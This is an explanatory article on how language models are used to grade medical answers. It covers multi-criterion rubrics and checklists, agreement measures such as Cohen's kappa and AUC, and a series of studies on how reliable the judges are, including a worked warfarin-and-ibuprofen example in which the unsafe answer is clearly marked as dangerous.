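# Grading medical answers with a language model: multi-criterion rubrics, sub-domain scores and reliability

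## What a language model does when it grades a medical answer

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade text, usually text written by another model. In medicine, the text may be an answer to a patient's question, a proposed diagnosis or a summary of a hospital record. The judge receives the text with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score, a label or a preference between two texts. Researchers use LLM judges because models now produce far more medical text than clinicians can read.

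The method comes from general chatbot evaluation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare chatbot answers to 80 open-ended questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety and had combined accuracy, relevance and every other quality into a single score.

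### Why the answers need grading at all

A program can mark multiple-choice exams against a key, and current models do well on them. But patients don't supply options to pick from, and models score much lower without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested twelve models on 2,576 medical exam questions, with and without the answer choices. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the choices to 50.9% without them. Every model lost roughly 24 points or more, and the MedGemma models, which Google had specialised for medicine, lost the most (40.0 and 37.6 points). In *ROUNDS* (2026), a benchmark of diagnostic questions, seven models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without.

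It is less clear how much of that is the models' fault. An exam question written around four options may have several defensible answers once the options are removed, while the marking still accepts only one. Scores also don't always fall without the options. In *ClinEdge* (2026), which draws on difficult real cases, seven models answered the same six cases in both formats, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed. Ten went from fail to pass when the model could write freely, and six went from pass to fail. Six cases are weak evidence about the direction of the change, but the changed verdicts suggest that the two formats measure different things.

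Multiple-choice questions may be good enough for ranking models, at least when the answers are in a document. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, multiple-choice and open-ended accuracy correlated at 0.948 across 23 models. But the correlation would be just as high if every model's open-ended score were thirty points lower, so finding out what a patient would read still requires looking at the text.

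Older automatic measures, such as BLEU from translation research and ROUGE from summarisation research, score free text by counting the words it shares with a reference answer. This can miss differences in meaning, since "the lump needs a biopsy" and "the lump needs no biopsy" differ by only one word. It can also miss agreement, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing but share no words. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with 40 clinical notes in which two note-writing models got nearly identical automatic scores, even though human reviewers found that one contradicted itself much more often about the patient's age, gender or body parts.

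(The automatic measures do sometimes win. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 134 studies, mention work on clinical summaries where LLM judges in some cases tracked the experts less closely than BERTScore, a measure that compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves.)

Expert reading is still the standard against which researchers check every other method, but it is slow. Genovese and colleagues report that a physician takes about ten minutes to evaluate a summary of a patient's records, while an LLM judge takes 22 seconds. In another project they describe, three clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from accounts of hospital stays, or a bit over seven minutes per statement.

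### What goes into the prompt, and what comes out

The grading itself is ordinary text generation. Somebody writes a prompt, a program pastes the answer into it, and the program then reads the verdict off the model's reply. The prompt usually holds:

- the question, as the patient or examiner put it;
- the answer to grade, or two answers if the judge is to compare them;
- sometimes a reference answer that an expert has written or approved;
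- a rubric, which is the full set of criteria with the scale and the rules for scoring each (a criterion being one stated quality, such as accuracy or completeness);
- the output format, so that the program can find the verdict.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use for their state exam. Ten physicians graded the answers, using the flashcard's answer as guidance, and nine judge models graded the same sets by the same criteria. An answer counted as "correct" if it was accurate and sufficiently complete, whatever its wording. It counted as "incorrect" if it contained a factual error or unsafe statement, lacked necessary information, or was too vague to judge. Raters who lacked the expertise to decide could choose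 "abstain".

The judges rarely used that last label, even though the prompt offered it. Seven of the nine abstained in at most 0.51% of their evaluations, while the physicians abstained more often on questions they found harder.

Rubrics vary widely in how precisely they define their criteria. The single-answer prompt from Zheng and colleagues tells the model to act as an impartial judge and give a rating from 1 to 10. It lists six factors to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) but doesn't define them, and creativity is probably not a suitable criterion for medication advice. The judges in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* used PDSQI-9, which defines nine attributes of a good clinical summary.

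A reference answer can greatly reduce grading errors. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to work out its own solution first, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and its solution was added to the prompt as a reference. GPT-4 got some of these problems right when it saw them alone, but the wrong answers in the grading prompt had misled it. This was maths, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but a fluent wrong diagnosis could plausibly have the same effect.

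Many prompts also include an instruction to write a short explanation before the score. A language model generates its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so the explanation can influence the score only if it comes first.

A grading program can also compute a fractional score instead of using the whole number that the model prints. G-EVAL, a grading method that Genovese and colleagues describe, averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4. Fractional scores help to separate texts of nearly equal quality.

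### Three formats

In *single-answer scoring*, also called "pointwise" scoring, the judge sees one answer and scores it. This method needs few gradings, since ten models' answers to a question take only ten. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two answers, and that the scores may shift if the judge model changes.

In *pairwise comparison*, the judge is given two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 comparisons per question. The format also introduces position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The better of two answers can still be dangerous, which matters more in medicine than in chatbot rankings.

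In a *pass-or-fail check*, the judge reports whether a text contains a defined fault. It could check a clinical note for contradictions about the patient's age, or an exam answer for disagreement with the key. The results are easy to count and easy for a clinician to verify, but the check finds only the faults that somebody thought to define.

Scoring answers separately and comparing them directly can lead a language model to similar preferences. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's single scores into preferences and compared these with its direct comparisons. The two matched in 95% to 97% of cases where neither produced a tie. With ties included, agreement fell to 70%, so in most of the disagreements one method produced a tie and the other didn't.

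Medical studies mostly have the model score one answer at a time, which is called pointwise scoring. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found pointwise scoring in 42 of 49 studies and pairwise comparison in seven. Its definition of pointwise scoring includes categorical labels as well as numbers, so the 42 would include studies that used pass-or-fail checks.

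### How to measure whether two graders agree

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers to which the clinician and the judge gave the same label. It can greatly overstate how good the judge is when one label is rare, and in medicine the rare label is often the one that matters.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: safe | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Clinician: unsafe | 6 | 4 | 10 |
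| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 84 + 4 = 88 answers, so percent agreement is 88%. But even random labeling would produce high agreement here, because each grader labels 90% of the answers safe. Two graders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and on "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for a total of 82%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

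kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.33 is poor. The table also shows that the judge caught only four of the ten answers the clinician found unsafe, a worse problem that neither figure shows directly. Labelling all 100 answers safe without reading them would give 90% agreement, higher than the judge's, but with a kappa of 0 and no unsafe answers caught.

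The gap also appears in real data. Li and colleagues, in the 134-study review, cite a judge of educational dialogues and discharge summaries with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Clinicians also disagree with each other. The physicians in the study by Philipp and colleagues had a mean pairwise kappa of 0.612 on whether an answer was correct, which is a more sensible standard for a judge than a kappa of 1.

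For scores on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how closely raters' scores match relative to how much the graded items differ. Suppose a clinician scores four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of ten, and the judge gives each of them one point more. The ICC is 0.93 in the version that counts a constant shift as disagreement. If the clinician instead gives 6, 7, 6 and 7, and the judge is again one point higher on each, the ICC drops to 0.40 because the answers differ less in quality. An ICC from one set of answers therefore doesn't apply to a set with a different spread of quality.

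Ordinary correlation is 1.0 in both of those cases. It ignores the extra point because it measures only whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the clinician's. (Pearson's version measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's how closely their rank orders match.) That is fine for ranking models but not for applying a pass mark, because a judge that is always one point too generous will pass answers that the clinician would fail.

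The last measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen good answer outscores a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table above yields 90 × 10 = 900 pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer. The judge puts the safe answer ahead in 84 × 4 = 336 pairs and the unsafe one ahead in 36, and gives both the same label in the other 528. Half of 528 is 264, so the AUC is (336 + 264) / 900, or 0.67. Unlike percent agreement, AUC is not inflated when most answers are safe. It does not set the cut-off between pass and fail, so someone still has to choose one before using the scores.

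### How common the practice is

Li and colleagues searched for studies from January 2023 to February 2026 and kept 134. Seven date from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The true number is probably larger, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases like "LLM as a judge" and would have missed a study that used GPT-4 to grade answers but didn't include such a phrase there.

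Fifty-four of the studies concern clinical decision support, which includes diagnosis, triage and a good deal of mental-health work. Another 28 concern processing clinical text, mostly notes and summaries; 24 concern medical knowledge and question answering; and 22 concern communicating with patients or training health professionals. Only a minority therefore grade answers to medical questions in the narrow sense, and much of what researchers know about language models as medical judges comes from related tasks.

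OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies, Google's in 35 and Anthropic's in 27 (many studies used more than one). The most common judge was GPT-4o, in 34 studies. In the studies that the reviewers compared, raw agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o, so the published results on judges, including these, mostly describe older models.

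Of the 134 studies, 132 used prompting to set up the judge, and only ten fine-tuned a model, that is, trained it further for the task. The smaller, 49-study review by Li and colleagues records prompt engineering in just 15 studies, most likely because it defines the term more narrowly. It also found that 40% of the studies did not report their prompt templates. Where the rubric exists only in the prompt, readers of those papers cannot tell what standard the judge applied.

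## Writing the criteria

If a prompt defines the standard vaguely, the judge model still returns a score, but nobody can tell what the score is based on. Writing a rubric means deciding whether to use the same criteria for every question or a separate checklist for each, whether to grade each criterion with a number or a yes or no, and how fully to define each number.

An invented example shows what depends on these decisions. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. It usually isn't. Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin, and the usual advice is to take paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) instead. Two models answer:

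- Answer A: "I'm sorry your back is giving you trouble. A short course of ibuprofen is fine with warfarin. Gentle stretching and a heat pad can help too. See a doctor straight away if you notice black stools or unusual bruising."
- Answer B: "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Use paracetamol."

Answer A is warm, fluent and dangerous. Answer B is correct but curt, and it omits the warning signs that A includes.

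A rubric with fixed criteria, the same for every question, could have these four:

- accuracy: the medical statements are correct;
- completeness: the answer contains what the patient needs in order to act safely;
- safety: a patient who followed the answer would not come to harm;
- communication: the answer is clear and considerate.

A checklist for this one question could have five items:

| Item | Answer A | Answer B |
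|---|---|---|
| 1. Advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | no | yes |
| 2. Explains that the combination can cause serious bleeding | no | yes |
| 3. Suggests a safer painkiller, such as paracetamol | no | yes |
| 4. Names a sign of bleeding that needs urgent care | yes | no |
| 5. States that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin | yes | no |

Item 5 describes a fault, so a "yes" counts against the answer.

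Without a checklist, a judge grading A's completeness must first work out what a complete answer would contain. If it misses the drug interaction, it will probably score A well for its sympathy, practical tips and warning signs. With the checklist, it only has to determine whether A advises against ibuprofen. The medical knowledge then comes from whoever wrote the checklist, so the checklist must be correct.

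### Fixed criteria or a checklist

Fixed criteria take little work because they only have to be written once, and they make scores on different questions easier to compare. PDSQI-9 uses fixed criteria for clinical summaries. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark of women's health questions, applies the same 23 criteria to every answer. Two of them cover bias and the patient's social circumstances, which a doctor writing a checklist about one drug could easily forget.

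The best-known checklists come from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each HealthBench criterion is a statement about the answer, worth between −10 and 10 points, and the judge decides only whether the answer meets it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" adds 7 points, and "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" subtracts 8. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria in that study described content to avoid.

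An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints three criteria for a question about neck pain from phone use. Advice on posture and symptoms earns 9 points, advice to text less and call more earns 6, and failing to say when to seek professional help loses 5. If these were the whole checklist, an answer with only the posture and symptom advice would score (9 − 5) / 15 = 27%, and an answer with none of this advice would score −5 / 15 = −33%.

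A checklist can show where an answer fails as well as how badly. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's criteria to grade the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. The summaries got 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Where the physicians who wrote the criteria had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it.

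The neck-pain criteria also show that good criteria are hard to write. The 6-point criterion makes two demands (less texting, more calls). HealthBench's grading prompt, reprinted in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tells the judge to count a criterion as met only if the answer satisfies every part of it, though items after "such as" or "including" are only examples. An answer that recommends less texting but doesn't mention calls therefore gets none of the 6 points. The 5-point penalty is also awkward because the judge has to say "yes" when something is missing. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for finance and law, has two rules that would catch some of these problems. Each criterion must cover exactly one aspect, and most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it.

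Physicians often disagree even on well-tested criteria. HealthBench reuses 34 criteria across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had applied one of these criteria to the same answer. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Criteria that called for a value judgment drew more disagreement than factual ones, but the features of wording and length that Borgohain and Mariathas tested explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A benchmark writer may therefore gain more by adding the patient's age and other medicines to the question than by refining the rubric, although even missing context explained only about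 3% of the variation.

#### Checking the checklist

Several groups have built checks into the writing itself. Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *PanCanBench*, wrote 3,130 yes-or-no criteria for 282 questions that patients and carers had put to a pancreatic cancer helpline. They worked in four steps:

1. Two oncology fellows independently wrote criteria for each question, after seeing answers from four models.
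2. Two judge models graded the same answers with each fellow's list. If their scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, a model reworded the list. The researchers also checked that larger models scored at least as well as smaller ones from the same family.
3. A model merged the two fellows' lists, combining duplicates and keeping items that only one of them had thought of.
4. A third fellow decided which criteria to keep and how many points each should carry.

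The check in step 2 finds unclear wording but not bad medicine, since two models can apply a wrong criterion with perfect consistency.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, test whether each rubric agrees with the clinician who wrote it. Their rubrics grade clinical notes, not answers to patients, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the note-writing software. A clinician reads three to five notes on the same consultation, picks the best and the worst, then writes a rubric. A judge scores both notes three times, and the rubric passes only if the lowest score for the best note is higher than the highest score for the worst. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, so nearly half did not reliably score even the clinician's best note above the worst.

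The rubrics that Shah and colleagues used scored the best note far above the worst, with a median gap of 82.9%. But they had selected those rubrics for separating these same notes, so the gap is weak evidence of how well a rubric would work on new notes.

A checklist can also contain medical errors. *Position* (2026) compared the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' own questions, with medical guidelines. A language model did most of the comparison and the researchers checked its work. They excluded 150 criteria on matters such as formatting. Of the remaining 985, 881 (89%) were supported by a guideline passage, 67 were not covered by the guidelines, and 28 contradicted them. The other nine concerned questions on which the guidelines report no consensus or a gap in the evidence. A criterion that contradicts the guidelines is worse than a missing one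 because it takes points from correct answers.

A more basic limitation is that checklists catch only the errors their writers foresaw. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, one model described Abraxane, a chemotherapy drug, as a targeted therapy, and no list could anticipate every mistake of this kind. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a separate check that split each answer into individual claims and counted a claim as false only if two judge models with web search both rejected it. OpenAI's o3 had the highest checklist score of the 22 models, at 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than other GPT models. In the warfarin example, an answer could pass all five items and still recommend a dangerous dose of paracetamol. With a fixed accuracy criterion, the judge would at least have a reason to look for such errors.

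A rubric can combine the two approaches. *Health-SCORE* (2026) grouped HealthBench's question-specific criteria by similarity of meaning, had experts clean up the groups, and wrote one general criterion for each. The result was 29 criteria that apply to many questions. This avoids writing a new list for every question, but a general criterion about drug interactions would not specify that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, so the judge would again have to supply that fact.

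### A number or a yes or no

Medical researchers often grade answers on a Likert scale, typically from 1 to 5, which psychologists developed to record how strongly people agree with a statement. The scale suits perceptions, such as whether an answer feels considerate. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) examined 19 papers in medical journals that used such scales to assess ChatGPT. Nine applied them to factual qualities, such as correctness or completeness, and only four to users' perceptions. In the other six, the meaning of the criteria was unclear.

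A scale can be more objective if each number stands for something countable. In *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA* (2024), an answer gets 5 if it has no medical errors, 4 if it has one, and so on down to 1 for four or more. Physicians who agree on what counts as an error will agree on the score. But the scale ignores how serious each error is, so answer A would get 4 out of 5 even though its one error could kill the patient.

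Yes-or-no items avoid arguments about what separates a 3 from a 4. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), trained annotators and a judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gave the same label to 3,685 of 3,864 checklist items, or 95.4%. This is raw agreement, which would look high if most items had the same label, and it covers only one model's responses. Zhao and colleagues found only moderate agreement on their yes-or-no criteria. Kappa averaged 0.53 between the judge and the fellows, and was 0.52 between two fellows. Even on item 3 in the warfarin checklist, graders could disagree about whether "ask your pharmacist for something else" suggests a safer painkiller.

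The drawback is that an answer gets no credit for partly meeting an item. *WHBench* uses three-level scales for four of its 23 criteria, and the judge in the study by Shah and colleagues can give any value from 0 to 1. A long checklist also partly solves the problem, because an answer that meets seven of ten items gets an intermediate score even if each item is scored all-or-nothing.

#### Whole answers or single sentences

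Graders can also rate an answer sentence by sentence. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CQA-EVAL* on 100 questions that patients had asked through a health app. Each question had three answers, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers for correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks, with three rating each answer. Each physician rated half of their assigned answers as a whole and half by the sentence, up to six sentences per answer.

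All ratings used a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". Bologna and colleagues then merged "agree" with "partially agree", and merged the two lowest ratings, because the finer distinctions added variation but no useful information. They also tried a two-level version of the sentence ratings, in which one incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect and one relevant sentence made it relevant.

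| Agreement among physicians (Randolph's kappa) | Whole answer | Sentences, three levels | Sentences, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

A grader can check whether a sentence is true on its own, but has to read the sentences around it to judge whether it is relevant. Risk communication is hard to grade in every format because the grader has to notice what the answer leaves out.

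These numbers aren't comparable with Cohen's kappas. In Randolph's version, chance agreement depends only on the number of labels, so kappa doesn't fall when nearly all answers get the same label. For the clinician and judge who agreed on 88 of the 100 answers in the first section, Cohen's kappa was 0.33, while Randolph's would be (0.88 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.76. Since the physicians rated nearly all the models' answers as correct, the agreement on correctness probably looks better here than it would on a more varied set.

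The format also changed which answers looked best. The physicians' own answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when graders rated each answer as a whole and 0.99 when they rated its sentences individually. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders had mistaken brevity for lack of content, which would also lower answer B's score. Rating the sentences took almost twice as long (460 seconds per answer, against 239), but ratings of three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings of all six.

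The judge, GPT-4o, benefited less than the physicians did. Bologna and colleagues gave it the physicians' instructions with small changes. With three levels, sentence ratings improved its agreement with the physicians on correctness and risks but reduced it on relevance. With two levels, agreement fell on all three criteria. An instruction that helps physicians grade more consistently may therefore help a model little, so it has to be tested on both.

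### How much to say about each level

If the rubric uses a scale, the prompt can give only the range, describe the two ends, or describe every level. The most direct medical test suggests that more description doesn't help.

Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, graded summaries of Russian health records, not answers to questions. Six models each summarised the records of 30 patients for radiologists about to read the patients' abdominal scans. Groups of three radiologists agreed on scores for the 180 summaries, and six mid-sized judge models scored the same summaries. The researchers varied the scale's length (4, 5, 7 or 10 points) and the amount of description.

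Scale length had no consistent effect, although the longer scales produced more erratic scores. One judge scored the same summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10 for completeness, even though it listed the same faults each time.

Describing only the two ends of the scale gave the best overall agreement with the radiologists, or tied for the best, for all six judges. Describing every level was never the best choice, and the judges tended to give lower scores when they had the full descriptions. Borisov and colleagues suggest that a judge with many details to check marks the text down as soon as it fails to find one of them.

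These differences are small. Agreement differed by at most 0.01 between giving no description and describing the ends of the scale, and describing every level lowered it by 0.01 to 0.05. The study measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, but 0.5 means no correlation when only two sets of scores are compared. Each figure probably compares one judge with the radiologists' agreed score, in which case the best overall result, 0.66, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.32. With 30 patients and judges this weak, the study gives little reason to describe every level, but it doesn't show that description does harm in general.

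The choice of criterion made a larger difference. The judges agreed with the radiologists most on relevance and completeness, and less on redundancy and structure. The researchers also wanted a criterion for the reader's overall satisfaction, but dropped it because they couldn't explain to a model what it meant. Some criteria that work for human graders apparently can't be adapted for a model judge.

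### Three rubrics for finding incomplete answers

DeLucia and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, compared rubrics at three levels of detail for finding answers that leave out something the patient needs. In the coarsest rubric, the judge rates omissions on a three-point scale (an omission of great clinical significance, one of little significance, or none). The second has five levels, defined by how much harm the omissions could do. The third is a checklist of yes-or-no items specific to the question, and the score is the share of items that the answer meets.

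They tested these on two datasets:

- MedExpert has 108 questions on prenatal care and young adults' mental health, each with answers from five models, or 540 answers in all. Clinicians had listed the omissions in each answer and rated their severity. An answer counted as incomplete if it had an omission worse than mild, which made 34% incomplete.
- From HealthBench they took 1,281 single questions from lay people, each with a ready-made "ideal" answer. An answer counted as incomplete if it met less than 75% of the physicians' completeness criteria, which made 77% incomplete.

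(It is odd that 77% of the "ideal" answers failed. Perhaps the physicians' lists ask for more than a good answer needs, or perhaps the cut-off is too high.)

The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B (which has extra biomedical training) and GPT-5 Mini. All are well behind the current models. For the three-point and five-point rubrics, DeLucia and colleagues also wrote longer prompts with graded examples. The table gives the AUC for telling complete answers from incomplete ones (0.5 is chance level).

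| Rubric | Llama, MedExpert | OpenBioLLM, MedExpert | GPT-5 Mini, MedExpert | Llama, HealthBench | OpenBioLLM, HealthBench | GPT-5 Mini, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Three-point, with examples | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Five-point | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Five-point, with examples | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
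| Checklist | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | (0.91) | (0.85) | (0.93) |

Leaving aside the three figures in brackets, the AUC ranges from 0.49 to 0.66. A hospital could not use any of these judges to decide which answers a clinician should read. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to read 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they picked at random.

The bracketed figures come from a circular test. HealthBench doesn't supply scores for its ideal answers, so DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade them against the physicians' criteria and treated the result as the clinicians' verdict. The judges in the bottom row then graded the same answers against the same criteria. Their high scores show that the models apply a given list of criteria similarly, but not that their grades match a clinician's opinion of the answer. The researchers excluded these scores from their conclusions.

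#### A lower threshold is not better judgment

Some of the other results may not show progress either, because a judge can catch more incomplete answers simply by calling more answers incomplete. Llama caught 4% of the incomplete answers from HealthBench with the three-point rubric and 47% with examples in the prompt.

Suppose 34 of 100 answers are incomplete, and a judge flags answers as incomplete at random. If it flags ten, it will catch three or four of the 34. If it flags 60, it will catch about 20. The share it catches rises from about 10% to 60%, but its AUC is 0.5 in both cases because it is equally likely to flag complete and incomplete answers.

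With the checklist, GPT-5 Mini caught every incomplete answer in MedExpert. But it must have flagged nearly all the answers, because only 34% of those it flagged were incomplete, the same share as in the whole dataset.

A detailed rubric makes the judge more likely to fail an answer because it gives the judge more chances to find something missing. The MedExpert checklists had six items on average and the pass mark was 75%, so on a six-item checklist, two unmet items were enough to fail an answer. The longer prompts also included instructions to search for missing information and to list what a real doctor would consider, so the study can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the instructions.

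The AUC varied a little more than DeLucia and colleagues suggest in describing it as flat throughout. On HealthBench, adding examples to the three-point prompt raised Llama's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 but lowered GPT-5 Mini's from 0.64 to 0.58. Llama's reached 0.65 with the five-point scale. No AUC exceeded 0.56 on MedExpert, where clinicians had judged the actual answers.

#### The same verdict for different reasons

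Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their explanations usually differed. DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini compare the two explanations in 8,725 such cases. The explanations named the same main omission in 24.6% of cases, overlapped in part in 45.2%, and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's explanation listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

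The judge's points in that case seem reasonable, and the clinician's list was probably incomplete. The study also does not report how often two clinicians would name the same omission. The low agreement on risk communication in the study by Bologna and colleagues suggests that they might not do so often.

When a judge flagged an answer that clinicians had accepted, the most common reason, in 50% to 81% of cases depending on the rubric, was a gap that the clinicians considered inessential. When it passed an answer that they had rejected, it had missed the omission entirely in 49% to 77% of cases. Examples reduced the second problem, but the judges then more often identified an omission and rated it as minor. These disagreements matter more than the score to anyone who plans to have a model rewrite answers using the judge's comments, because the rewrite would often add the wrong things.

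### Having a model write the checklist

On MedExpert, DeLucia and colleagues had no physicians' criteria, so the judge models wrote their own from two similar HealthBench questions. The resulting AUCs of 0.50 and 0.51 suggest that writing criteria is harder than checking answers against them. But physicians' time is expensive, so several groups have tried to improve on this approach.

The simplest way to have a model write rubrics is to give it the same materials as the experts. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same guidelines and sample answers as their oncology fellows. GPT-5's rubrics ranked the models being graded in mostly the same order as the fellows' rubrics, but the scores were 17.9 points higher on average. A pass mark set using the fellows' rubrics would therefore be far too lenient for answers graded with GPT-5's.

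Shah and colleagues had o3 write rubrics for their clinical notes at about a thousandth of the cost of clinicians' rubrics. They measured agreement between rubrics with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. In the first four versions of the software, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other better than with the model's. In later versions, agreement between clinicians and the model was 0.42 to 0.46, and agreement between clinicians was 0.38 to 0.43. Part of the reason is that the notes had improved so much that most scored near the top, which left too little difference between them for even two clinicians' rubrics to rank them consistently.

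#### Looking up the evidence first

A model that writes criteria from memory may leave out the very facts it would miss when grading. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, have the model search for the facts first. Their system, which uses Llama 3.3 70B throughout, works as follows:

1. It turns the patient's question into three to five web searches, limited to authoritative medical sites, and merges the best five results into one summary.
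2. It splits the summary into single facts, including warnings and reasons not to use a treatment.
3. Separately, it works out what the patient wants from the answer and what important information the question leaves out.
4. It writes weighted criteria from both lists.
5. It checks the draft against both lists, adds what is missing and deletes what has no support.

For the warfarin question, the first search would very likely find the interaction with ibuprofen, so the checklist would include it even if the model would have omitted it without the search.

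Chen and colleagues tested the rubrics in three ways. They first measured what share of the physicians' criteria the rubrics covered, using 254 HealthBench conversations. The system's rubrics covered 50.2%, compared with 40.8% for rubrics GPT-4o wrote in one step, 6.3% for those Llama wrote in one step, and 4.2% for a generic rubric. Only 29.2% of the system's own criteria matched anything the physicians had written. The rest may be padding, or sound points that the physicians left out, but we can't tell which from this test.

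The second test used pairs of answers that differed in one clinically important detail, such as a missing warning or a change in how urgently the patient should seek care. With the system's rubrics, the judge scored the original above the altered version in 38.2% of pairs, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o's rubrics, 27.8% for the generic one and 18.5% with no rubric. That is an improvement, but the other 61.8% of pairs were ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the verdicts give 0.382 + 0.618 / 2 = 0.69, well below the AUC of 0.977 that Chen and colleagues report.

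In the third test, a small model revised its answers using each kind of rubric, and a judge scored the answers against the physicians' criteria. Scores rose from 59.0% to 68.2% with the system's rubrics, 65.7% with GPT-4o's and 74.1% with the physicians'. When the model had no rubric and was only told to find its own weaknesses, it reached 64.4%.

Most of the system's advantage seems to come from step 3. Removing it lowered coverage of the physicians' criteria by 14.6 points, while removing step 2 lowered it by only 0.4 points. Much of what physicians ask of an answer evidently concerns the particular patient and isn't in the medical literature.

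*GAPS* (2025) derives every criterion from clinical guidelines. It criticises HealthBench because physicians chose and weighted its criteria without giving reasons, so different questions may have different standards. But guidelines rarely cover how to speak to a frightened patient, so a rubric based only on them would probably miss much of what step 3 supplies.

### When the criterion gives away the verdict

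A judge's verdict should depend on the answer, but in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) could often predict the verdict from the criterion alone. They had a small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, apply HealthBench's criteria to answers from four models. They then trained a classifier to predict the judge's "met" or "not met" from the text of the criterion, without the question or the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, whereas guessing would score 50% however common each label is.

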